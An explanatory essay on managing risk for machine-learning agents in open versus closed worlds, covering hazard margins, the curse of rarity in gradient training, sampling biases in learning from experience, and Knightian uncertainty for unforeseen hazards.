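# Open-world and closed-world risk management for machine-learning agents

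## Closed and open worlds, and how risk is managed in each

The safety of a machine-learning system depends partly on whether it can encounter situations its designers did not prepare it for. In a closed world, the possible situations and dangers are fixed and the training covers them. In an open world, situations keep appearing that neither the designers nor the training data covered. In *Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds*, Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Gilpin (2023) argue that current methods suit closed worlds, and that practice on known, static risks leaves a system unprepared for open ones.

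### Basic terms

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a Go program, a robotaxi, or a language model that books flights through software tools. A hazard is a situation likely to lead to harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends multiplying the two, as engineers usually do. In an insurance example from *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024), a 1% chance of losing 1,000 amounts to an expected loss of 10, so a premium of 15 costs more than the risk it removes, though most people would pay it anyway. A mitigation is anything that lowers the likelihood or the severity of a harm. For example, a lid on a frying pan makes a fire less likely, and a fire blanket limits the damage if one starts.

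Draughts is a closed world because the board, the kinds of piece and the legal moves are fixed, so a player who has learned them will not meet a new one. Cycling to work is an open world. A cyclist who knows about potholes, ice and car doors may still find a mattress in the lane. The mattress is a novelty, meaning a change in the environment that training and design did not cover.

For classifiers, *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) defines the closed world as Y_test = Y_train, meaning that the categories encountered in use are exactly those in the training data. In an open world, Y_train is only part of Y_test. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on cats and dogs, which carries the implicit assumption that no other classes exist. When shown a horse, the model can only answer "cat" or "dog", and according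 to Zhu and colleagues, models tend to give the wrong answer with high confidence.

This formal version is too narrow for agents. Familiar objects can form an unfamiliar scene, and the machine itself can change. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) counts a flat tyre and the loss of power steering among the novelties a car may face. Most surprises in an open world are unspectacular, and many belong to a long tail of events that are each very rare but not rare as a group. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with stop signs, which may be tilted, half hidden or made of LEDs. A driver should sometimes disregard a stop sign, such as one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer.

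### Designing for a closed world

Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, sets out how engineers design a safety-critical system on closed-world assumptions. They take four steps.

1. They define the task and the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which the system may run. For a robotaxi this could be certain streets in certain weather.
2. They list the known hazards. Dietterich treats a hazard as a region of state space, where a state is a full description of the situation at one moment (every position and speed, say) and state space is the collection of all such descriptions.
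3. They put a margin of safety around each hazard. His driving example is a gap of at least two metres between the car and any pedestrian, cyclist or stationary obstacle.
4. They search for the control policy, the rule that assigns an action to each state, that does the task best while respecting the margins.

The engineers look for the policy π that maximises performance J(π), subject to d(s, H_i) ≥ m_i for every listed hazard H_1, …, H_n and every state s that the policy reaches. Here d(s, H_i) is the distance from state s to hazard H_i, and m_i is the required margin.

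When the list is incomplete, step 2 fails, and the later steps cannot repair it. A hazard H_(n+1) that nobody listed has no margin, so it does not constrain the search. Optimisation can make this worse, because cutting cost, weight or travel time pushes a design towards the edge of what the constraints allow. If an unlisted hazard lies just over that edge, a small change in conditions is enough to reach it. Dietterich uses the phrase "robust yet fragile" for such designs, which withstand the listed hazards but are vulnerable to new ones.

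A listed hazard can also go undetected if the margin measures it poorly. Suppose a pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way. The car logs a gap of two metres and therefore no problem, although only the jump prevented a violation. Dietterich calls this a counterfactual near miss.

In Dietterich's own earlier work, entomologists collected about 100 specimens from each of 54 groups of freshwater insects, and his team trained a classifier that identified insects from those groups with roughly 90% accuracy. American streams hold some 1,200 species, and nets also bring up leaves and trash, so the team needed a way to flag anything outside the 54 groups. In 2011 they estimated an equal error rate of 20%, which means that when the system is set so the two error rates match, it would accept a fifth of the items outside the groups as familiar and reject a fifth of the insects within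 them as unfamiliar. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was not usable until someone solved this problem.

Dietterich draws four nested regions: the task, what the system can represent, what its designers know about, and what is possible. Older systems could represent little beyond the task. Foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data, can represent nearly everything their designers know about, though he warns that their knowledge may be unreliable. They do not close the gap between what designers know about and what is possible.

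The four steps also simplify what safety engineers do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes hazard identification as an iterative process that continues through a system's life, so a good engineering team reopens the list whenever something goes wrong. The closed-world agent is one part of a larger arrangement that includes people, and in Dietterich's account only the people currently notice disturbances and compensate for them. How well this works depends on how quickly they can extend the list. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), adverse events are generally known and observable in the fields that gave rise to conventional risk regulation; drug regulators, for example, know what liver damage looks like. With the most advanced AI systems, even identifying possible events is particularly hard, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), because there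 is little historical experience and the uses keep changing.

### The challenges of Amos-Binks and colleagues

Amos-Binks and colleagues start from anticipatory thinking, the everyday habit of identifying and mitigating risks in advance, like taking an umbrella when it might rain. Their central claim is that learning to do this for severe but rare dangers conflicts with the "observational bias" on which machine learning depends. This bias pulls training towards what appears often in the data and away from what appears rarely or never.

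They compare current AI systems to insurance agents. A home insurer deals with a small, stable set of risks, such as fire and flood, and has ample records of how often each occurs and what it costs. The insurer uses these records to calculate premiums, and householders buy cover according to their budget and tolerance for risk. In their account, the unknown risks in an open world far outnumber the known ones, and their number is growing. An agent in an open world has to withstand risks it has not identified. When it observes a new risk, it has to weigh it against the old ones and find new mitigations.

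Go and the strategy game StarCraft are examples of closed worlds. Both have known risks and well-documented countermeasures, which makes them well suited to learning through repetition. StarCraft counts as closed because its units and rules stay fixed, even though it hides much of the map from each player. A closed world does not guarantee safety, however, as researchers have found exploitable weaknesses in very strong Go programs.

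The paper then proposes two sets of challenges. The perception challenges are for agents whose view of the world is imperfect and whose mistakes have serious consequences, mainly self-driving cars. One challenge concerns rare objects. Whenever a deployed vision system mislabels an object, testers feed it into a generative model (a program that produces new images resembling its inputs) to create a family of similar cases, such as faded stop signs or odd shadow patterns. Developers test the next version on the whole family. The other challenge concerns rare scenes, such as a truck carrying traffic lights. A vision system may identify each light correctly and the car may still brake on a motorway, because the system has no information that traffic lights are normally stationary. Here the generative model would change the orientation of common objects or the objects around them, for instance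 by laying road signs on the ground. Amos-Binks and colleagues want knowledge of the physical world built into the generator so that the scenes it produces could occur in reality.

The cognition challenges assume that perception works and test whether an agent can manage its exposure to risk as it discovers new dangers. They take place in Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup, a video game with permanent death in which the player descends through a randomly generated dungeon to retrieve the Orb of Zot. The game has more than 600 kinds of monster and about 100 levels, and some monsters appear only below a certain depth.

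One challenge is long-term strategy. The player spreads experience over 33 skills, and poor choices often prove fatal only much later. The dungeon also has 24 themed branches, some full of poisonous monsters and others of corrosive ones, and a player who enters without the right protection will probably die. The other is short-term tactics, which involve deciding when to retreat, when to fight in a corridor so that enemies come in smaller groups, and when to use up a life-saving item. Because the dungeon is different each time, an agent may meet an uncommon situation only once. Amos-Binks and colleagues therefore want an agent to guard against the worst outcomes even when it cannot predict which outcome will follow. In 2022 they described the game as unsolved for AI.

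The game may not be an open world, because its monsters are all in the program code and an agent that played enough games would eventually meet them all. Amos-Binks and colleagues partly concede this. They call the game open for any learner that starts without a complete model of the environment, a model that probably only the lead developers have. By that standard, openness depends on the learner's experience as much as on the world, and the game becomes less open as the learner practices.

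The paper offers a diagnosis and proposes some tests, but it reports no experiments. It does not run an agent through the dungeon or test a vision system on generated scenes. The solutions it sketches, which combine logical reasoning with learning from a few examples, are also suggestions. Evidence for the diagnosis has to come from elsewhere.

The argument is also weak in its account of adversarial robustness. Amos-Binks and colleagues write that work in this field "focuses on model poisoning", which is the corruption of training data by an attacker, but that is only one branch of it. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish poisoning, which happens during training, from adversarial examples, which an attacker creates at test time by altering the input to a finished model. The test-time work is closer to the open-world problem than Amos-Binks and colleagues allow. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest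 that systems hardened against an adversary's worst case may also cope better with accidental bad cases.

The insurance analogy is imperfect because the risks to a home change over time. Project Syndicate's *Black Swans of August* mentions "hundred-year floods" that occur every few years, and concludes that a model which makes such events nearly impossible is wrong. Still, an insurer with outdated flood estimates knows that floods exist and can reprice the risk. The householder's world is somewhat less closed than the analogy implies, and it differs from an open world in degree.

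### Known, unknown and rare

Risk managers often sort hazards with a two-by-two grid called the Rumsfeld matrix. Yu and colleagues' version sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them from evidence. The driving examples below are illustrative.

| Cell | Meaning | Example for a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | People have verified the risk and monitor it | A child runs out between parked cars |
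| Known unknown | People expect the risk but do not fully understand it | Low sun on a wet road confuses the cameras in some conditions |
| Unknown known | Evidence exists, but the people in charge do not apply it | A published failure that the safety team has not read about |
| Unknown unknown | Nobody responsible for the system has identified the risk | Traffic lights on a truck, before anyone reported the problem |

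Most safety benchmarks, by the count of Yu and colleagues, test only known knowns.

A hazard's place in the grid depends on whether the grid describes the engineers' knowledge or the model's. Valdenegro-Toro uses the model's, which can put a hazard in a different cell. For example, car engineers know about deer, but a deer is out-of-distribution (unlike the training data) for a vision system trained without any pictures of deer. Engineers can fix this by collecting such pictures, but they cannot do the same for a hazard none of them has thought of.

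Rarity concerns how often something happens, while "unknown" concerns what somebody knows, though people often confuse the two. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall ever. Almost nobody expected it, but the analyst Elaine Garzarelli had turned pessimistic in early September and predicted an imminent collapse on television a week before the crash, and the fund manager Paul Tudor Jones also foresaw it. Somebody predicts a crash in most years, so a few correct predictions are weak evidence that crashes are predictable, but they do show that people knew a crash was possible. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) makes the stronger claim that large market crashes come from identifiable mechanisms such as herding and borrowing, and that its author's research group gave advance warning of several. A problem can also be common but unknown.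 If a detector fails to detect wheelchair users, it fails every day, and the fault stays unknown until somebody checks.

A risk manager computes expected loss as p_1L_1 + p_2L_2 + … + p_nL_n, with one term for each event the manager has identified, where p is the event's probability and L is the loss it brings. A rare event has a small p but can still dominate the total if its L is large enough, which is why *Tail Events and Black Swans* says that risk management that ignores such events is often inadequate. An unknown event has no term in the sum. *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events* (2018) defines black swans in this strict sense, as events that cannot enter the decision. Between rare and unknown events are those that people can list but cannot assign a probability to, which the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty in 1921.

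In Lee and colleagues' model, the world does not change, but the agent perceives a certain event as impossible when its true probability is small and positive. The agent also underestimates the loss the event would cause. The event has a term in the sum, but the agent has set its p to zero, so it acts exactly as if the hazard were unknown to it. A rare hazard in a stable world can therefore do the same damage as an unknown one if training drives its apparent probability to zero.

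The argument of Amos-Binks and colleagues thus contains three claims, which need different evidence:

- Agents learn rare hazards poorly. This concerns hazards that are in the training data but seldom appear there. It would be false if agents did as well on the rare cases as on the common ones, without special treatment.
- Agents handle unforeseen hazards poorly. These are hazards that neither the data nor the designers' list contains. An agent that met real novelty and carried on competently, or stopped safely, would count against the claim.
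- Fixed tests miss both kinds of failure. If so, an agent can score well on a static benchmark and still be dangerous in service, and the score will give no warning.

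## Why learning from data teaches rare hazards poorly

A car company might have three clips of a child running out from behind an ice-cream van, among millions of clips in which nothing happens. Amos-Binks and colleagues' first claim is that a system trained on such data will learn the hazard poorly, even though the engineers know about it and the data contain it. Much of the case for this is arithmetic, because training works on averages and three clips barely change an average over millions.

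### Training by averaged gradients

A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters. For each training case, a formula called the loss scores how bad the output was. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. The training program moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

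Ideally each step would follow the average gradient over everything the system may encounter, but nobody can compute that. The program instead draws a random batch of n cases, computes the gradient Y_i of each, and uses their average (Y_1 + … + Y_n)/n as an estimate. The estimate is correct on average, but any single batch is off by a random amount because gradients differ from case to case. This random error, called noise, is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so a batch four times as large has half the noise. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, often works the same way, except that the program raises an expected reward instead of lowering a loss.

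### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, examine this estimate when only a tiny share of the cases has anything to teach about safety. They divide all cases into a set A of ordinary ones and a set B of rare, safety-critical ones, and compare two estimators:

- All cases: μ_all = (1/n) Σ Y_i
- Hazardous cases only: μ_B = (1/n) Σ Y_i · 1_B(X_i)

Here X_i is the i-th case, and 1_B(X_i) equals 1 if that case belongs to B and 0 otherwise. Both expressions average over all n cases, but the second replaces the gradient of every ordinary case with zero.

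The comparison needs one condition, E[Y · 1_A(X)] = 0, which means that ordinary cases push the parameters in no consistent direction. They still push them about at random. Under this condition, Liu and Feng prove that both estimators have the same expected value, the true gradient μ, and that μ_B never has the larger variance (the square of the noise). A further assumption lets them put a size on the gap:

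Var(μ_all) ≥ Var(μ_B) / ρ

where ρ is the share of cases that are hazardous. In a preprint with the same title, Liu and Feng (2022) give one in a million as an example of ρ. At that rarity, averaging every case produces at least a million times the variance of using the hazardous cases alone.

The proof also assumes that a case's squared gradient is independent of whether the case is hazardous, so that E[Y² · 1_B] = ρE[Y²]. For a single case, Var(Y · 1_B) = E[Y² · 1_B] − μ² = ρE[Y²] − μ². Since ρ is at most 1, this is no more than ρ(E[Y²] − μ²), which is ρVar(Y). Liu and Feng justify the independence assumption by noting that a network's parameters usually start at random values, so at first its gradients have little to do with whether a case is hazardous. They add that the assumption fits best early in training and that practical use does not strictly require it.

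Suppose a model has a single parameter and one case in a million is hazardous. Gradients have a mean of 0 in ordinary cases and 1 in hazardous cases, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, so the signal in one hazardous case equals the noise in one case. The true average gradient is then 10⁻⁶.

If one case in a million is hazardous, a batch of 1,000 contains a hazardous case about 0.1% of the time. Even then, that case adds only 1/1,000 to the average, while the noise is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, roughly thirty times as large. Averaged over all cases, the signal from hazardous ones is about 10⁻⁶. The noise falls to that level when 1/√n = 10⁻⁶, which takes n = 10¹² cases. Spreading these cases over many steps instead of using one batch makes little difference, since noise averages out across steps much as it does within a batch.

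If only hazardous cases contribute, the variance per case falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the signal equals the noise after 2 million cases. The reduction is a factor of 500,000 rather than the theorem's million because the average squared gradient here is 2 for a hazardous case and 1 for an ordinary one, a twofold departure from the independence assumption. Those 2 million cases contain only about two hazards. Ignoring the ordinary cases removes their noise, but someone still has to wait for hazards to happen or produce them artificially.

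Liu and Feng write that the variance grows exponentially with rarity, which is easy to misread. They measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, so one in a million has a rarity of 6, and "exponentially" means that the variance grows tenfold each time the hazard becomes ten times rarer. This growth also depends on the variance of μ_B staying roughly constant as hazards become rarer, but in the example it falls in proportion to ρ. The variance of μ_all stays near 1 however rare the hazard is, while the signal shrinks. The preprint also describes the problem as a shrinking signal-to-noise ratio, which is the better description.

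Engineers have dealt with imbalanced data for decades, using methods such as giving rare classes more weight. According to Liu and Feng, existing methods usually handle imbalances below a thousand to one, but the imbalance in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to one. A dangerous event may also consist of several errors in a row, such as a camera system mislabeling the same object in frame after frame, and such a sequence is rarer than any single error in it.

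### The pull of the average

Even if the program could compute the true average loss without noise, a rare hazard could add less to it than a common minor error. A one-in-a-million hazard that costs 1,000 adds 0.001 to the average, while an everyday error that happens 1% of the time and costs 1 adds 0.01. Removing the everyday error improves the average ten times as much, and the hazard would have to cost 10,000 to count equally. This is an example of the observational bias that Amos-Binks and colleagues describe. The bias does harm only if training time or model capacity is limited, because a system with enough of both would eventually fix both problems.

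Gradient descent can learn rare hazards much more slowly than common ones. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) analyse a toy problem in which each class of data has its own parameter. Under plain gradient descent with step size α, a fraction (1 − απ)^t of the initial error in that parameter remains after t steps, where π is the frequency of the class. With α = 1, the error halves in 69 steps for a 1% class and in about 693,000 steps for a one-in-a-million class. This slowdown occurs even without sampling noise, and using a larger step size to offset it would destabilise learning on the common classes.

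Kunstner and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network. They took a standard set of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images in each of ten classes, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half of the data. Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, made progress on both halves. Since developers commonly train language models with Adam, this handicap is much smaller in practice than the formula suggests. However, the experiments measured loss on the training data, so they show that a network can fit rare examples but not that it will handle new examples of the same kind. The common and rare classes also differed in frequency by a factor of only a thousand.

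Common and rare cases can also compete for a model's capacity. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on ordinary web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies (*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*). When the biographies made up 20% of the text, each one was less than a millionth of it, and a model with 70 million parameters memorised almost nothing from them even after seeing each about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to climb steadily only when the biographies' share passed 30%.

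Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack. A model of limited size lowers its average loss most by storing whatever gives the largest reduction per unit of capacity, and below a certain frequency a fact reduces the loss too little to justify the capacity it takes up. Training for longer on the same mixture barely helps, because the proportions stay the same. The threshold falls as models grow, so the result is most worrying for small models. A biography is also an arbitrary fact that a model can only memorise, whereas a hazard often resembles other things the model has learned. A network with a good representation of children and of parked vans does not need to store the ice-cream van separately.

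### Learning from experience

An agent that learns by acting gathers its own data instead of receiving it from somebody else. Research on people has identified two biases that this can produce.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between gambles. Half the students read the odds. The others could press two buttons as often as they liked to see sample outcomes, then chose one button to play for real money. One problem offered a sure loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, with the gamble slightly worse on average. The gamble was chosen by 36% of the students who read the odds and 72% of those who sampled outcomes. In the other problems too, rare outcomes influenced choices less when students learned about them from experience than when they read the odds.

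Small samples explain much of this. The typical student stopped after about 15 presses, split between the two buttons. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, as did 6 of the other 13. There is an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that a 1% event won't appear in 20 draws, and the same chance that a one-in-a-million event won't appear in 200,000. The 18% of learners who do see the 1% event in 20 draws would estimate its frequency at 5% or more from their own sample. The samples are therefore right on average across learners, even though most learners never see the event.

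Hertwig and colleagues also found a recency effect. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%, and recent draws are unlikely to include a rare event. Critics replied that sampling error could account for the whole gap between choices based on reading the odds and choices based on experience. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error does not explain all of it. The dispute matters less here than in psychology, because sampling error affects any learner with few draws, human or not.

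The second bias comes from avoidance. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named it the hot stove effect. A learner that repeats what went well and avoids what went badly stops collecting data about anything that once went badly. If the bad experience was a fluke, the learner never finds out. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that sampling the option less often is enough to cause the bias. In his example, an option pays zero on average with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results average above zero, but only once more if they do not. The learner's final average is −0.141 in expectation, because one more try dilutes a bad start less than ten more tries dilute a good one. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) shows the same downward bias in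 data gathered by standard machine-learning algorithms that choose what to sample next.

This error makes an agent too cautious, which can itself be unsafe because the agent stops learning about whatever it avoids. A delivery robot that slips on one wet ramp and then avoids all ramps does not learn which ramps are slippery or how to descend them, so it will be no better prepared when a ramp is the only way out. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but makes the learner more likely to persist with options that really are bad.

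The opposite error, thinking an option is safer than it is, corrects itself because the learner keeps choosing the option until the harm occurs. For a rare and severe hazard, this means the learner corrects the error only by having the accident. If the first accident destroys the agent, it learns nothing, and every agent still running has a clean record whether the danger is one in a hundred or one in a billion. More exploration does not solve this. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every environment has to keep trying everything and so, under fairly general conditions, ends up either destroyed or unable to reach the states in which it could be destroyed.

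Developers are better placed than the agent to learn from a crash, because they can examine the wreck and let a simulated agent crash as often as they like, but learning may still be difficult. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a simulated hazard in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. Unguided exploration often led to an immediate collision, and the researchers used human demonstrations and corrections to train an expert policy that could guide the agent. *Differentiable Model Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Mobility at Urban Intersections* (2026) reports that a standard algorithm's performance collapsed repeatedly during training in traffic simulations, and attributes this to fatal errors that end the episode and leave poor data for the next update.

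Near misses offer a way around this problem because the agent survives them. Liu and Feng argue in their preprint that the hazardous set must include near misses, because the gradient has to reflect successful escapes as well as crashes. Liu's group has since trained a driving system on both near misses and crashes. In simulation, near misses were a thousand times as common as crashes, and the combined data improved the vehicle's safety performance by 90% at a test track, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026). The announcement does not define the measure of safety performance.

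### Mastered cases and recorded severity

Two objections weaken the gradient argument, and the earlier example shows by how much. First, once a network handles ordinary cases well, their gradients shrink and add less noise, while the hazards it still gets wrong keep large gradients. The independence assumption then fails in a way that helps the network learn those hazards. Second, if the loss or reward weights a crash a thousand times more heavily than a clumsy turn, the gradient of a hazardous case grows accordingly.

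| Change to the example | Cases needed, averaging all | Cases needed, hazardous only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10¹² | 2 million |
| Ordinary noise falls to a tenth | 10¹⁰ | 2 million |
| Ordinary noise falls to a thousandth | 3 million | 2 million |
| Hazardous gradients grow a thousandfold | 3 million | 2 million |

Either change can remove nearly all the excess noise. A severe hazard can also outweigh everyday errors in the average. If a one-in-a-million hazard causes a loss of 100,000, it adds 0.1 to the mean loss, ten times as much as the everyday error. The curse of rarity is therefore not inevitable, and it is strongest when training begins and when the objective treats all mistakes alike. The right-hand column stays the same, however, because it still takes 2 million cases to encounter about two hazards, and adjusting the averaging cannot supply hazards that have not occurred.

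In practice, neither remedy works as well as the table implies. Ordinary noise falls to a thousandth only where the right answer is predictable, and a driver cannot always tell whether the car ahead will turn. Liu and Feng also point out that a safer vehicle gets into fewer dangerous situations, so hazards become rarer in the data as the vehicle improves. If they fall from one in a million cases to one in ten million and nothing else changes, recovering the signal by averaging all cases takes a hundred times as many cases. One response is to seek out the remaining failures. *RefineDrive* (2026), for example, runs an already capable driving model through its training scenarios and collects those in which the model causes a collision or leaves the road, so that further training can concentrate on them.

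*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which trained a car to turn left at a T-junction, warns that larger penalties produce larger gradients, which can disrupt learning, and that this limits how large a useful penalty can be. Agents can also forget what a penalty taught them. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied agents that learn from a store of their recent experiences. Once an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, it stops generating examples of it. The old examples drop out of the store, and the network's estimates drift until the agent repeats the catastrophe. A heavier penalty did not prevent this, because it disappeared from the store along with the examples. Lipton and colleagues had more success adding a second network that predicted imminent catastrophe from a separate,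 permanent store of dangerous states. On simple test problems, agents with this second network avoided the catastrophe indefinitely.

Finally, someone has to record how severe an event was. One of Dietterich's counterfactual near misses will count as good driving during training unless an engineer has written a measure that detects it.

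## Arguments about hazards that no training set contains

The curse of rarity applies to hazards that appear in the data at least occasionally, which developers can reweight or simulate. Amos-Binks and colleagues' second claim concerns hazards that appear in no data and on nobody's list, so developers can't reweight or simulate them. Much of the argument for this claim is from first principles and starts with an old distinction in economics.

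### Risk and uncertainty

Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they can list the outcomes but not their odds. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of uncertainty: whether the American president in six years will be a Democrat.

Some events cannot be listed in advance. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King point out that nobody could have estimated the probability of the wheel's invention beforehand, because anyone able to describe the wheel would already have invented it. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) use "Knightian uncertainty" mainly for such unknown unknowns. They call an agent robust if it succeeds, or at least fails gracefully, in situations that nobody could have foreseen. They argue that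 machine learning largely neglects this ability because the assumptions in its standard mathematics exclude such situations.

### What a Markov decision process leaves out

Reinforcement learning usually describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- a set of states
- a set of actions
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
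- a reward R for each step

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of R_1 + γR_2 + γ²R_3 + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a delivery robot trains in a simulated city and then works in the real one. The standard set-up assumes that P is the same in both cities and never changes. If electric scooters arrive on the pavements a year later, P changes, and training never rewarded the robot for coping with such a change. Lehman and colleagues find other assumptions that hide danger in a similar way.

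| Assumption | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| The transition rule is fixed | New road users, new laws, new habits |
| Later rewards count for less | Harm that arrives long after the action that caused it |
| Each training episode is independent of the others | Motor wear that builds up from one trip to the next |
| Performance is one agent's average | Hundreds of identical cars failing on the same day in the same rare weather |

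With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a crash 100 seconds away counts for about 0.00004 as much as a crash now.

New hazards are left out less because of the mathematics than because designers do not think to simulate them. A state can include the date, the traffic laws and the number of scooters, so a large enough Markov decision process could represent almost any change. But training never covers those things unless designers put them into the simulator. Researchers have also developed versions in which the transition probabilities may vary within set ranges, but Lehman and colleagues reply that somebody has to choose the ranges, and a range around known behaviour does not cover a new kind of road user.

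### New mushrooms and new tasks

Lehman and colleagues imagine an agent that decides whether to eat a mushroom from two measurements, cap size and thickness. Its neural network trains on edible and deadly species and learns a boundary between them. The agent then finds an unfamiliar species whose measurements resemble those of edible ones.

Suppose a meal is worth 1 and death is worth -10,000, so eating is worthwhile only if the chance of poison is below about 1 in 10,000. If the network was trained on 50,000 edible mushrooms with similar measurements and no deadly ones, its estimate may well be below that. The estimate is sensible for more mushrooms of the same species, but those 50,000 examples are weak evidence about a different species. Lehman and colleagues conclude that the agent should leave the mushroom alone because it is new.

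An agent that detects something new must also decide how to respond, and the right response depends on the situation. Someone who refuses an unfamiliar mushroom only misses a meal, but a car that stops suddenly on a motorway whenever it sees something new may cause an accident.

Meta-learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to new ones. Lehman and colleagues argue that this still assumes a closed world. The researcher chooses a distribution of tasks instead of a single task, but the test tasks come from that same distribution. For example, a robot trained in thousands of mazes does best in a new one by taking a few steps to find out which kind of maze it is in, then using the solution it has already learned for that kind. It never has to work out an unfamiliar task, so its training doesn't reward the ability to cope if the maze floods.

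This argument is about what the training objective requires. A trained network may generalise further than that, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### When preparation makes an agent brittle

Lehman and colleagues also claim that optimising against anticipated risks can make an agent more vulnerable to unanticipated ones, like the designs that Dietterich calls robust yet fragile. Suppose an airline's simulator includes headwinds that raise fuel use by up to 5%. The cheapest plan that is safe in the simulator is to carry 105% of the fuel needed without headwinds. If an airport closure that the simulator does not model raised the requirement to 120%, the plane would crash, while a less carefully optimised plane carrying 130% would land. Lehman and colleagues cite the 2007 mortgage crisis as a historical example and attribute it partly to models that assumed defaults on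 high-risk loans could not become highly correlated.

Preparing for known hazards can also help with new ones. Fuel carried for headwinds is just as useful during an unexpected delay over the airport, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that hardening a system against an adversary may help with accidents too. The outcome depends on whether the new hazard calls for the same protection as the old ones. Lehman and colleagues' examples and mechanism show that the effect they describe can happen, but not how often.

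### Two strategies for an unknown future

Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect problems, add others they think might arise, train one policy on all of them and deploy it. The alternative, which evolution follows, is "diversify-and-filter", in which a process keeps producing different solutions and later events eliminate those that fail. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels from Europe reached the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and spread rapidly, although they had not evolved for North American conditions in particular.

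The mussels are a favorable example, because a species that made the same journey and died on arrival would have attracted less notice. Evolution also makes mainly life as a whole robust, not particular groups of organisms. Trilobites lasted more than 200 million years and still died out. Selection that works by letting failures die is unacceptable for cars on public roads, so engineers would have to run it in simulation, using tests that people choose.

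One of Lehman and colleagues' proposals still depends on anticipating hazards. It would train many different policies under ordinary conditions and discard those that fail on unusual cases written by people or language models. Another proposal largely avoids this weakness by sorting training data by date and exposing competing language models to each later period in turn, so that the surprises come from history. The paper reports no experiments with either proposal.

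### Objections

Some economists reject Knight's distinction. Milton Friedman wrote that people can be treated as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues reply that a caveman had no basis for estimating when someone would invent the graphics chip. A defender of Friedman could answer that the caveman only needs to add "something I haven't thought of" to his list of possible events, with a probability and a loss. This entry can justify general reserves like spare fuel, but it doesn't help him choose which reserves to hold, and its probability is a guess that data can do little to correct in advance.

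There is also evidence that people do not behave as Friedman supposed. In a choice associated with the economist Daniel Ellsberg, people tend to avoid a box with an unknown mix of marbles. If they did so because they expected mostly losing marbles, they should prefer that box once the winning and losing colours are swapped. They tend to avoid it both times, and Grau-Moya and colleagues note that no single fixed belief about the mix explains that. This evidence does not establish whether avoiding the box is a good choice.

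A more practical objection is that larger models trained on more data may generalise well enough. Lehman and colleagues accept that large models are useful in many open-world situations, and they suggest that much of language use may be interpolation between abstract patterns. The strength of the objection then depends on how many new hazards are familiar things in unfamiliar combinations. The truck carrying traffic lights is one example, since a system that understands both trucks and traffic lights could work out what it is seeing. Lehman and colleagues list invented references and novel puzzles among the failures that scale had not fixed, but they call such failures a moving target, and models have improved greatly since. Their examples are now weaker evidence than their argument that no theory guarantees sensible behaviour far from the training data.

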